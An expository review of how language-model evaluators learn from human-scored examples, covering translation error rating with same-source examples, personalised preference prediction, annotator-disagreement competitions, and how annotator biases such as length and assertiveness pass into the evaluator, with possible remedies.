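|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Answers to varied questions (Flask) | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| Stories (TheNextChapter) | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Conversations (TopicalChat) | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Roscoe) | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |

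Perplexity beat the general prompt on five of the eight datasets, and all three prompts on two. It did best on aspects of writing quality, where its average correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting. For fluency alone, it reached 0.43, while none of the prompts exceeded 0.32. It did badly where a grader has to follow an argument or a conversation.

Perplexity's lead on writing quality is less solid than it looks, because it includes a correlation of exactly 1.000 for harmlessness. That is hard to believe for real human scores unless there were very few of them. Across the other six writing aspects that Murugadoss and colleagues list, the average correlation is 0.47 for perplexity and 0.45 for the prompt that names the aspect. They also had no perplexities for GPT-4, which was the best evaluator when prompted. So perplexity is no replacement for a good evaluator, but it is surprising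 that it competes at all, since the model is never asked about quality.

A text's predictability to the model is one more criterion that might fit the scored examples, and it probably has a high prior. (BARTScore, one of ICE's competitors on SummEval, works on much the same principle.) Annotators often give high scores to smooth, conventional prose, so a handful of their scores will rarely contradict this criterion. The evaluator could then agree with them fairly well without inferring anything about their standard. It would fail on texts like the summary about Radamel Falcao, which reads smoothly but scored low for consistency.

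One can use any open model that reports token probabilities to check whether the evaluator is mainly scoring how predictable a text is. If its scores follow perplexity closely, and it no longer agrees with people when texts have similar perplexity, the examples have probably taught it little about what the annotators valued.

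## How the evaluator picks up one annotator's habits

Four people rated how closely the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" match in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4, so none of them gave the average rating, 1.25. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset that includes this pair.

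If one annotator scored all the examples in a prompt, the evaluator may learn that person's habits as well as the task. Or it may learn only the task, and agree with that annotator no better than if someone else had scored the examples. To find out which, one can replace the examples with another annotator's and see whether agreement with the first annotator falls.

### The Specialist method

Developers of translation systems usually test each new system on the same few sets of source texts, and people have already rated older systems' translations of those texts. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, built an evaluator that uses these old ratings. Their Specialist method grades a new translation in four steps:

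1. Find the earlier translations of the same source text that one annotator has rated.
2. Put each of them in the prompt with the source and that annotator's rating.
3. Add the source once more, followed by the new translation.
4. Let the model write the rating.

Each source gets its own set of examples, often from a different annotator than the previous set. Jain and colleagues did the opposite with ICE, where no test article appeared among the examples.

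Here, professional translators rate a translation by marking each faulty phrase and giving it a category and a severity, following a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). For one Chinese customer review, the evaluator marked "I'm sorry that" as a minor style error and "the country" as a major mistranslation. The prompt lists the error categories and defines three levels of severity, so the examples supplement written criteria rather than replace them.

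The measure of agreement is an F1 score over the characters of the translation. Precision (P) is the share of the evaluator's marked characters that the annotator also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the evaluator also marked. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), here multiplied by 100. A character gets half credit if the evaluator and annotator both marked it but disagree about severity.

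Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 1.5 Pro on data from the 2023 WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. The data covers 12 systems for English–German and 15 for Chinese–English. They treated each system in turn as the new one, which left 11 or 14 rated translations as examples.

| Evaluator | Average F1, 2023 data |
|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 with three fixed examples) | 31.99 |
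| XCOMET (a model trained on marked errors) | 33.50 |
| Gemini with the same pool of examples, shuffled across sources | 34.65 |
| Gemini with the Specialist method | 51.59 |

The gain over shuffled examples was also large with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 13 to 18 points. With Gemini, the method beat shuffled examples on all 27 translation systems except the weakest English–German one. F1 was lower overall on the 2024 data, where the method scored 35.59 and shuffled examples scored 24.46.

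Three examples per source were enough to beat XCOMET. F1 kept rising up to 7 examples for English–German and 12 for Chinese–English, and adding shuffled examples to the full set did not help. The English–German test has 460 sources, so someone would first have to rate 1,380 translations to provide three examples for each. That makes sense for a test set that a team will use for years, but much less sense for a one-off evaluation.

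Most people who want to grade by example have scores, not marked errors. Finkelstein and colleagues also tried a version in which each example ends with a number from 0 to 100 and the prompt briefly describes the scale. They measured how often the evaluator ordered two translations of the same source as the annotator did, counting ties:

| Test | Shuffled examples | Same-source examples |
|---|---|---|
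| English–German, 2023 | 52.32% | 56.77% |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 49.32% | 55.93% |
| English–German, 2024 | 47.96% | 56.78% |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | 68.43% | 68.58% |

The method also works with bare scores, though it did better with marked errors. This measure covers the order of the scores, not their level. The lack of any real gain for Spanish is informative because Spanish was the only language pair for which the organizers had not assigned all translations of a source to a single annotator.

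### Copying from the examples

Given 11 rated translations of the same sentence, the evaluator could do fairly well by looking for phrases that the annotator had already marked. Finkelstein and colleagues wrote a simple program, the Parrot, that does only this. It marks a phrase in the new translation as an error whenever the same phrase was marked in the examples.

The Parrot had an F1 of 27.59 for English–German and 36.52 for Chinese–English, compared with 45.71 and 57.47 for the Specialist evaluator. For English–German, the Specialist found many errors that the Parrot missed (recall of 46.4 against 29.9) and raised fewer false alarms (precision of 45.0 against 25.6).

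In one Chinese source text, the writer points out that a headline uses one word for "customer" and the article uses another. An earlier system translated this as "The title is still a customer, but the text becomes a customer", and the annotator marked part of it as wrong. The new translation kept the contrast by using "customer" for the headline and "client" for the article. It shared some wording with the earlier one, but the evaluator correctly did not mark that wording again.

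In a stricter test, the researchers removed from the examples every error that the annotator had also marked in the new translation, so the evaluator could not copy a correct answer word for word. F1 fell to 38.32 and 50.72, still well above the results with shuffled examples.

Even so, about two thirds of the errors the evaluator marked in this test either contained a phrase marked in the examples or were part of one. The Parrot matches only exact repeats, so it understates what copying with small adjustments could achieve. For example, another Chinese review calls a mattress extraordinarily thick, and various systems wrote that it was "not generally thick", "not typically thick" or "not usually thick". An evaluator that has seen an annotator's verdict on one of these phrases can apply it to the others, which requires some understanding of the sentence but not necessarily of the annotator.

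### Swapping the annotator

Three different annotators rated each of the 2023 translations, one in each round. Finkelstein and colleagues could therefore keep the same source and translations in the examples and change only whose ratings they used. They always compared the result with the first annotator's ratings.

| Examples in the prompt | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, same source | 45.71 | 57.47 |
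| Another annotator, same source | 30.80 | 38.83 |
| Same annotator, one other source | 22.85 | 31.27 |
| Mixed annotators and sources | 31.49 | 37.80 |
| *No evaluator: the second annotator's own ratings* | 34.91 | 38.68 |

With the second annotator's examples, F1 fell by 15 and 19 points, to about the level of shuffled examples. The evaluator then agreed with the first annotator roughly as well as the second annotator did, or slightly less well for German. So the advantage of the method depends on having ratings from the person whose judgments the evaluator is meant to match. Another person's ratings of the same translations gave almost no benefit by this measure.

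The effect appeared across annotators. Ten annotators had each rated a portion of the German translations, and on every portion the evaluator did better with examples from the person who had rated it than with another annotator's, by 9 to 25 points. Eight annotators had all rated the same 270 Chinese–English translations, and there too F1 was generally highest when the examples and the test ratings came from the same person.

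The evaluator saw 14 of the first annotator's ratings and the second annotator saw none, so the evaluator's higher F1 (57.47 against 38.68) does not mean that it judges translation better than a professional. Its lower score after the swap does not mean that its ratings got worse either, because it loses points if it learns from the second annotator to mark a real error that the first one overlooked.

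This probably happened often. When the researchers used the merged ratings from the second and third rounds as examples, recall for Chinese–English rose from 41.3 to 53.9 while precision fell. They suspect that the first annotators had missed errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a later study from an overlapping team, supports this, although it did not test the Specialist method. In that study, professional translators revised finished ratings of news texts from the same year. They left 81% to 83% of the marked errors unchanged when the ratings happened to be their own, and 62% to 67% when the ratings were a colleague's. But they also added 30% to 41% more marked errors to their own first attempt.

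An annotator's ratings are consistent enough for an evaluator to imitate, but they include oversights that the annotator would correct on a second look. Imitating these ratings may or may not do harm.

### PERSONAJUDGE

Few people have a dozen ratings of other outputs for every text they want to grade. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers the more usual case, in which the examples are one person's judgments of unrelated texts.

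Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or neither. One task was to judge which answer was more helpful, and the other was to judge which was more harmless. Each task had 700 conversations, each judged by three people. There were 21 annotators per task, and each made 100 judgments, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks. The annotators then watched a replay of their on-screen activity and explained their choices aloud. For each person and task, 40 judgments formed the example pool and the other 60 were held out.

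The experiment varied three things, with four options for each:

- The examples contained only the judgments, or added a log of clicks and scrolling, the spoken reasons, or both.
- The prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples.
- The evaluator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier.

The evaluator first decided whether the person preferred either answer and, if so, which one. The prompt named the quality being judged (helpfulness or harmlessness) without defining it, and told the model to follow the person's pattern instead of its own opinion. The table shows the share of held-out judgments that the evaluators predicted exactly, averaged over the four models and, where there were examples, over the four example counts.

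| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and click logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, reasons and click logs | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Judgments alone helped a little on harmlessness and hardly at all on helpfulness. Adding the reasons brought another 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, but only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. The reasons, which also act as written criteria, took about five minutes per item to collect, while a judgment took less than one. Using that time to collect more judgments might not have helped much, because accuracy leveled off at around four examples. On harmlessness, it rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight.

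He and colleagues compared these predictions with ones based on other people's examples, to separate the person's habits from the general benefit of seeing examples. They used only conversations that had both kinds of prediction, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Number of examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: others' | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
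| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

Across all settings, a person's own examples were better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Both differences were significant, so the evaluators did pick up something personal. He and colleagues say that the advantage is absent with one example and grows with more, as one would expect of real personalization. That is true of harmlessness, but on helpfulness the advantage was already 4.0 points with one example and was 4.2 with eight.

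He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the conversation, which happened in 20% of cases for harmlessness and 23% for helpfulness. The evaluators gave the annotator's answer in 36.7% of these cases for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. He and colleagues stress that predicting the majority's answer would score zero here, which is true by definition, but picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%.

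The evaluators departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did. Some of that could happen without any learning, since a conversation that divides people is probably also hard for a model. The answers they chose are more convincing evidence. When an evaluator and the annotator both departed from the majority, the evaluator chose the annotator's answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

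### The most frequent label

PERSONAJUDGE did not reliably predict people's answers better than a rule that uses no language model and always guesses each person's most frequent past answer. Averaged over all 64 settings, it was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.95 and p = 0.14).

That average includes the click logs and the single-example prompts, which did badly. The setting that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8%, about 8 and 9 points above the rule. But they picked it as the best of many settings on the same held-out items, so it needs to be tested on new items before anyone relies on the difference.

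Part of the problem may lie in how the researchers chose the examples. Annotators said "neither" in 44% of harmlessness judgments, while the models without examples almost never did. How often a person says "neither" also seems stable. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the rates on the two tasks correlated at 0.73. Yet for the first decision, the researchers tried to include equal numbers of examples with and without a preference, regardless of how often the person said "neither". The prompts for someone who says it 20% of the time would then have the same mix as the prompts for someone who says it 60% of the time.

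Balancing the examples therefore removed the information that the simple rule uses. Even with examples, the models returned "neither" in only 10% to 20% of harmlessness judgments. Examples in their natural proportions might have worked better, though they could have left out a rare answer. The prompt could also include how often the person gave each answer in the past.

### Why same-source examples may carry more

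In both studies, the evaluator agreed better with a person when it saw that person's own examples rather than other people's, which is good evidence that examples can convey individual habits. The effect was much larger in translation, though F1 and accuracy are different measures and the tasks have little in common. Apart from the task, the most obvious difference is that the translation evaluator saw the annotator's ratings of the same source.

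A simplified model shows why this could matter so much. Suppose an annotator's score differs from the score that the evaluator would give by itself by

h + g + e

where h is the annotator's general severity, g is the annotator's opinion about this particular source, and e is random noise. For example, g might reflect a belief that the exaggeration in the mattress review is essential to its meaning. The evaluator corrects its score by the average difference it sees in 11 examples. If h, g and e are independent, average zero and each have a variance of 1, the expected squared error in the correction is:

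| Examples, all from the same annotator | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 outputs for the same source | Var(e)/11 | 0.09 |
| 11 outputs for 11 other sources | Var(g) + (Var(g) + Var(e))/11 | 1.18 |
| 11 outputs for one other source | 2 Var(g) + Var(e)/11 | 2.09 |
| No examples, so no correction | Var(h) + Var(g) | 2.00 |

Examples from other sources show how severely the annotator scores but not what they think of the source being scored, and adding more such examples won't remove the error caused by not knowing that opinion. Examples from only one other source are worse, because the evaluator treats the annotator's opinion of that source as a general habit.

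This fits an odd result in the swap experiment. Eleven of the right annotator's ratings, all for one wrong source, did worse than a random mixture of annotators and sources. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the random mixture sometimes included the right source. But with 460 English–German sources and 11 examples per prompt, the right source would appear in only about 2% of prompts, too few to explain a gap of almost 9 points. The model explains the gap better, though the lack of variety in the examples may also have contributed.

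The Spanish result also fits this explanation. When different people have rated the translations of one source, their opinions differ, and same-source examples lose most of their value. The Spanish annotators also marked few errors, so there was less to learn from them. The method also brought no significant gain on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers that was not collected with one annotator per question. But there the evaluator with shuffled examples already agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

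An annotator may also be more consistent across translations of the same source sentence than the model assumes. Someone who sees the same mistake in six translations of a sentence will probably decide once how serious it is and then repeat the verdict. That verdict helps the evaluator grade a seventh translation, but it is little help in predicting how the person would treat a different sentence. The large gains in translation are therefore better evidence that the evaluator learned what an annotator thinks about particular sentences than that it learned a standard the annotator applies everywhere.

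### Predicting individual annotators in LeWiDi 2025

The swap experiment did not include the second row of that table, one person's ratings of many different sources. This is the normal situation for someone with a handful of scored examples. Besides PERSONAJUDGE, the best evidence on it comes from the 2025 edition of LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements), a competition in which research teams predicted how particular annotators had labeled particular texts. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organized it, used four datasets:

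- sarcasm in conversations, rated from 1 to 6 by 872 people
- irony in online replies, labeled yes or no by 506 people in nine languages
- the question pairs, rated from −5 to 5 by four people
- pairs of sentences that four people labeled according to whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither

The winners, Sorensen and Choi (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), filled each prompt with as many of one annotator's past ratings as fit into 3,000 tokens, on average between 16 and 35. The prompt also described the task and gave details such as the annotator's age and gender. They used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which they had trained further on other datasets with human disagreement and on the competition data. The runners-up, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), trained no model for this task and gave GPT-4o ten of the annotator's past ratings.

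| Method | Sarcasm | Irony | Question pairs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Winner | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Winner, with one example | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no further training | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |
| GPT-4o, ten similar examples | 0.175 | 0.294 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

(Lower is better. Irony and sentence pairs show error rates. The other two show the average distance from the annotator's rating as a share of the scale.)

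On three of the datasets, models that received only a description of the task and the annotator's ratings did far better than a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Irony was much harder, and Leonardelli and colleagues found that only the winning system beat the baseline there by a significant margin. Ignatev and colleagues also tried Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but both did worse than the baseline, with error rates of 0.375 or more. They attributed this to the models' weak support for some of the nine languages.

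This baseline predicts the same label for everyone, so it is also easier to beat than the one in PERSONAJUDGE. An evaluator could beat it on the question pairs just by learning which numbers each of the four people favors.

Cutting the prompt to one example raised the winner's error on every dataset. Leaving out age, gender and similar details made a small but significant difference on irony and no significant difference elsewhere. Extra examples can help a model learn the task as well as the person's habits, and Sorensen and Choi did not test other people's examples as a control. For the question pairs, though, the model had already trained on 400 ratings from each of the four annotators, and the prompt included the annotator's identifier. That should have been enough training for the task, yet the error still nearly doubled with only one example in the prompt. This suggests that the model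 relied on the ratings in the prompt to infer how the person rates.

Ignatev and colleagues describe models learning one annotator's habit. One of the four people rating question pairs gave a 0 to most pairs whose questions did not contradict each other, even unrelated questions, which the others would give a negative number. The models tended to do the same when predicting this person's ratings, and they never predicted a 0 for two other annotators who rarely gave one.

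The models had more trouble when people read a text differently. In one exchange, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and the time when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another person replies, "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic. Ignatev and colleagues use it as an example of texts that look straightforward and on which the models often predicted that everyone would agree. A few ratings are enough to see how a person uses the number 0, but it is much harder to infer their sense of irony from yes-or-no labels on unrelated jokes.

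### How many examples a habit needs

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how visible individual habits are in two of these datasets, the question pairs and the sentence pairs, where each rating comes with a short written explanation. They trained a simple classifier to recognize which of the four annotators had produced a given label and explanation.

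On the sentence pairs, the classifier was right 42% of the time when it used a numerical representation of the whole item, compared with 25% for guessing. The content of the sentences obscured the differences between people. Removing much of that content raised accuracy to 57%, and averaging 50 responses by the same person raised it to 96%. Individual habits were therefore real and stable, but hard to detect in any single response.

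The annotators are probably recognizable largely from their explanations, since the four differed in how much they wrote and how often they hedged. A bare score has neither feature, so recognizing an annotator from scores alone would probably take even more examples than recognizing one from explanations.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether small models could imitate each annotator from 50 examples in the prompt. On the question pairs, Qwen3-4B matched the person's exact rating 41% of the time, up from 29% without examples. Fine-tuning it on the person's ratings raised this to 45%. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B's average error on the 11-point scale rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.3 points, while fine-tuning cut it to 1.5. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller for much larger models, especially in predicting the labels, but these models were not consistently better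 at imitating the individual.

The Specialist method needs far fewer examples, perhaps because it handles content differently. Chen and colleagues had to subtract each item's content by calculation before the differences between people became clear. When every example in a prompt has the same source, most of the content is already the same, and the examples differ in the translation and what the annotator thought of it.

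## Annotator biases that pass through the examples

If an evaluator can learn from examples that an annotator gives unrelated questions a 0, it can also learn that the annotator believes confident writers. A bias is a consistent tendency to let something irrelevant affect the score, such as the tone of a factual claim or the dialect of its author. Random errors in the scores partly cancel out over many examples, but a bias shifts the scores in the same direction each time.

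### Biases in human scores

Severity is the simplest bias, and trained annotators may have little of it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared the scores of two trained raters on four sets of 350 school essays. The raters' average scores differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale. Eleven language models that graded the same essays with a rubric were all harsher than the raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the scale. For these essays, the models' own severity was a much larger problem than any that could have come from the raters' scores.

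A halo effect occurs when someone's overall impression of a text influences their scores for separate aspects. It is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli estimated each essay's quality and each rater's severity, removed both from the scores, and correlated what remained across aspects. For the trained raters, these correlations were between 0.36 and 0.59. They fell to between 0.00 and 0.26 without the language models' scores in the calculation, so the size of the halo effect is quite uncertain.

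Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a more direct sign of it. They had crowd workers check chatbot responses for ten kinds of error, and mixed in some responses to a different request. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than the others to state something false or contradict themselves. The workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

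In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write cautiously or assertively, and crowd workers again looked for errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of about 60 responses in each style themselves.

| Style the model was told to use | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
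| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The samples are small, so the differences the researchers found between styles could be partly due to chance, but chance cannot explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Hosking and colleagues also found that people gave longer responses higher overall scores, until the responses became repetitive. A longer response may deserve a higher score because it contains more useful information, but the preference for length is a bias if scores also rise when the extra words add nothing.

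Annotation instructions can create patterns too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowd workers wrote questions after seeing a few sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples shared one pattern of wording, and 61% of the workers' questions followed it. In one dataset about the duration of events, all the samples contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers tested instructions without samples on two datasets, the patterns were much less common.

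These workers wrote texts rather than scoring them, but instructions can also influence scores. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had just checked the response for a list of errors, and from people who had never seen the list. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every error on the list. An overall score therefore depends partly on what else annotators are asked about.

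Some biases differ between social groups. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts, some of which were prejudiced against Black people. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs in a survey, the less racist they found the prejudiced posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservative participants also rated these posts as less racist (−0.44), and they rated harmless posts in African American English as more offensive than others did.

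Black participants found the prejudiced posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The correlation between race and rating was only about 0.1, so annotators' race predicts their ratings much less well than their beliefs do, but few datasets record beliefs. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 participants, the associations were in the same direction, but fewer were statistically significant.

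### How a bias reaches the evaluator

One could test directly whether an evaluator learns such a bias by adding half a point per 100 words to the scores in a prompt, leaving the texts unchanged, and checking whether the evaluator starts to reward padding. This experiment would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have published it, even in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

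Annotator biases can pass to the evaluator most simply through the scores themselves. Replacing one translator's ratings with another's changed which errors the evaluator marked, so it can pick up differences between annotators, but that experiment did not separate biases from legitimate differences of opinion. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) mentions a practical case where adding one example of a four-point answer shifted an evaluator's scores for unrelated answers. This shows that scores can be sensitive to a single example, but not that the evaluator learned anything about the annotator.

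The selection of examples can also introduce bias, even if every score is right. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave five models two-category classification tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. All 16 examples in a prompt had correct labels, but the examples of one category were the longest available and those of the other were the shortest. The models then did worse on test texts whose length did not match the examples of their category.

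The effect generally appeared at around eight examples and grew with more examples. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the categories was enough to cause it. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and were sorting texts, not grading them. Still, a user who illustrates a high score with long essays and a low score with short ones creates the same kind of link between length and score.

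A link between length and score can also arise by accident. Suppose the two are unrelated in the example pool and both roughly follow a bell curve. In a random draw of 4 examples, their correlation will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about half the time. This falls to 21% of the time with 8 examples and 5% with 16. Prompts with fewer examples are therefore more likely to contain an accidental link, although Schoch and Ji's results suggest that models also learn less from it.

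Examples are rarely chosen at random. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people usually illustrate a task with good cases or with outputs from a strong system. This skews the mix of scores and can also tie high scores to one system's style.

The choice of annotators matters in the same way. Of Sap and colleagues' 641 participants, 13% were Black. If three people drawn at random from this group scored each example, 66% of the examples would have no score from a Black annotator. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about sampling that ignores group membership. It also warns that a few labeled examples may make a model more accurate without removing its demographic bias.

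Finally, examples can reinforce a bias that the model already has. High-scoring examples reinforced the essay grader's generosity in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, and Ahmad and colleagues suspect the same of their video-question evaluator. Likewise, a few examples from annotators who prefer longer answers may be enough to strengthen a model's slight bias toward them.

### When the test scores have the same bias

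If the same annotators scored both the examples and the held-out items, a test on those items cannot reveal a bias the annotators share, and an evaluator that learns the bias does better on the test.

Suppose the annotators add half a point per 100 words, regardless of quality. One evaluator ignores length and adds the average bonus of 2.5 points to every text, so that its average score matches theirs. Another gives exactly the annotators' scores.

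| Text | Quality | Words | Annotators' score | Evaluator that ignores length | Evaluator that copies the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and weak | 3 | 200 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Long and weak | 3 | 800 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Short and good | 5 | 200 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Long and good | 5 | 800 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

The copying evaluator matches the annotators' scores exactly, while the one that ignores length has a mean absolute error of 1.5 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with them. A developer relying on these scores would choose the copying evaluator. However, the evaluator that ignores length has a correlation of 1.0 with true quality, compared with 0.55 for the copying one, which ranks the long, weak text above the short, good one.

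Neither testing on more held-out items nor checking whether the evaluator's errors grow with length would reveal the bias, because an evaluator that copies the bias makes no errors by this measure. If the developer's next system writes equally good texts that are 200 words longer, both the evaluator and the annotators will score them one point higher.

This problem can be large with real annotators. In Hosking and colleagues' data, an evaluator that never reported a factual error in an assertive response would agree with the crowd workers on 97.8% of those responses, but with the researchers on only 75.4%.

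Parmar and colleagues measured a similar effect in two sizes of a model trained on seven of their datasets. They tested each size separately on questions with and without the wording pattern from the instructions. The smaller model scored 7% lower on average on questions without the pattern, and the larger one 3% lower. When they trained only on questions with the pattern, the gaps widened to 25% and 8%. Most of this weakness would not show up on a test set full of questions with the same pattern.

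### The psychological depth study

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes an evaluator that passed a held-out test and then failed on new texts. It scored short stories on five aspects, such as empathy and narrative complexity. Its prompts contained 5, 7 or 10 human-scored stories along with personas. For each aspect, the researchers chose the combination of model and prompt that agreed best with human scores on the held-out stories. The resulting ensemble had a Spearman correlation of 0.644 with human scores, which is probably an overestimate because they chose the combinations using the same stories.

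They then used the evaluator on 60 new pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other from an earlier or related model without this training. Seven students read every pair and chose the story they preferred.

| Comparison | Students' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the evaluator scored it higher | Its average lead on the 1–5 scale |
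|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (default effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% | 0.21 |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% | 0.41 |

The contrast between 98.3% and 55.2% is a little unfair because it compares individual votes with the evaluator's decisions, in which even a small lead in score wins a pair outright. For the DeepSeek pairs, a fairer comparison is between the evaluator and the majority of students. They agreed on only 30% of the 20 pairs. The evaluator preferred DeepSeek-R1 in 19 pairs, so the majority must have preferred it in 5 or 7. In one pair, all seven students chose DeepSeek-V3's story, but the evaluator scored DeepSeek-R1's higher.

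Writing style explains some of the lean. The evaluator gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length. A preference for predictable text doesn't explain the lean. The researchers measured perplexity with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the evaluator, and the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs.

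The lean probably comes from the evaluator's own models, since each of the five combinations in the ensemble favored the reasoning models in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that were not ties. Three of the five used the same Llama model, so they are not independent. However, the researchers did not run the evaluator on these pairs without examples, so the examples may have weakened the lean, left it unchanged or even caused it. The people who scored the example stories were not the seven students and may have had different tastes. The stories they scored came from Reddit and 2023 language models, so no example could have shown how they would score a story by GPT-5.

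The students also disagreed widely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so there was hardly a common human standard to match. Even so, an evaluator given human-scored examples, with a respectable held-out correlation, showed a near-unanimous preference that new readers did not share.

### Remedies

To counter a known bias, the example set can include two answers that differ only in the suspect feature and have the same score. For instance, a 200-word answer and a version of it padded to 800 words, both scored 3, contradict the rule that longer is better.

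Schoch and Ji's results support the general idea. They biased models by fine-tuning them on 200 examples in which length predicted the category, then added 16 examples to the prompt. Randomly chosen examples largely removed the bias, while examples with the opposite link between length and category reversed it. The aim should therefore be to break the link rather than reverse it. No one seems to have tried matched pairs with an evaluator that grades.

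Someone has to score the matched pairs, and the annotators in the example above would give the padded answer three extra points. A user who overrules them and gives both versions a 3 has adopted the criterion that padding should not count, even though the prompt never states it. Other matched pairs, kept out of the prompt, can also test the evaluator. If its score rises when only padding is added, it has a length bias, however closely it agrees with the annotators.

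Averaging scores from several annotators helps when some are harsh and others lenient, but it does not remove a bias they share. Hosking and colleagues collected about four judgments of each response and apparently used the most common answer, yet their crowd workers still missed most of the errors in assertive text. A majority vote may even make this worse, because one careful annotator who looks up a claim and finds it false can be outvoted by three who did not check.

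Majority votes also tend to hide minority views, as *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) notes from earlier research. In their second study, Sap and colleagues instead had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rate each post. A similar panel could score the examples for an evaluator. But if its members disagree strongly, their average may be a score that none of them would give, and a separate prompt for each view may be better.

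To reduce halo effects, a user can have different people score different aspects, so that one person's overall impression doesn't influence all the scores. The evaluator should also score each aspect separately, as ICE does. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score each aspect of an essay in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But separate calls can't remove a halo effect that is already in the example scores. If an annotator marked a summary down for consistency because the grammar annoyed them, the 2.0 in the consistency prompt still reflects the grammar.

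In adjudication, experts review the scores, discuss disagreements and settle on a final score. This is too expensive for most large datasets, but a prompt may need only four to sixteen examples, which a few experts can check carefully in an afternoon. These experts have their own biases, and a language model used as the adjudicator can too. Ahmad and colleagues report that theirs favored the more lenient annotator's scores.

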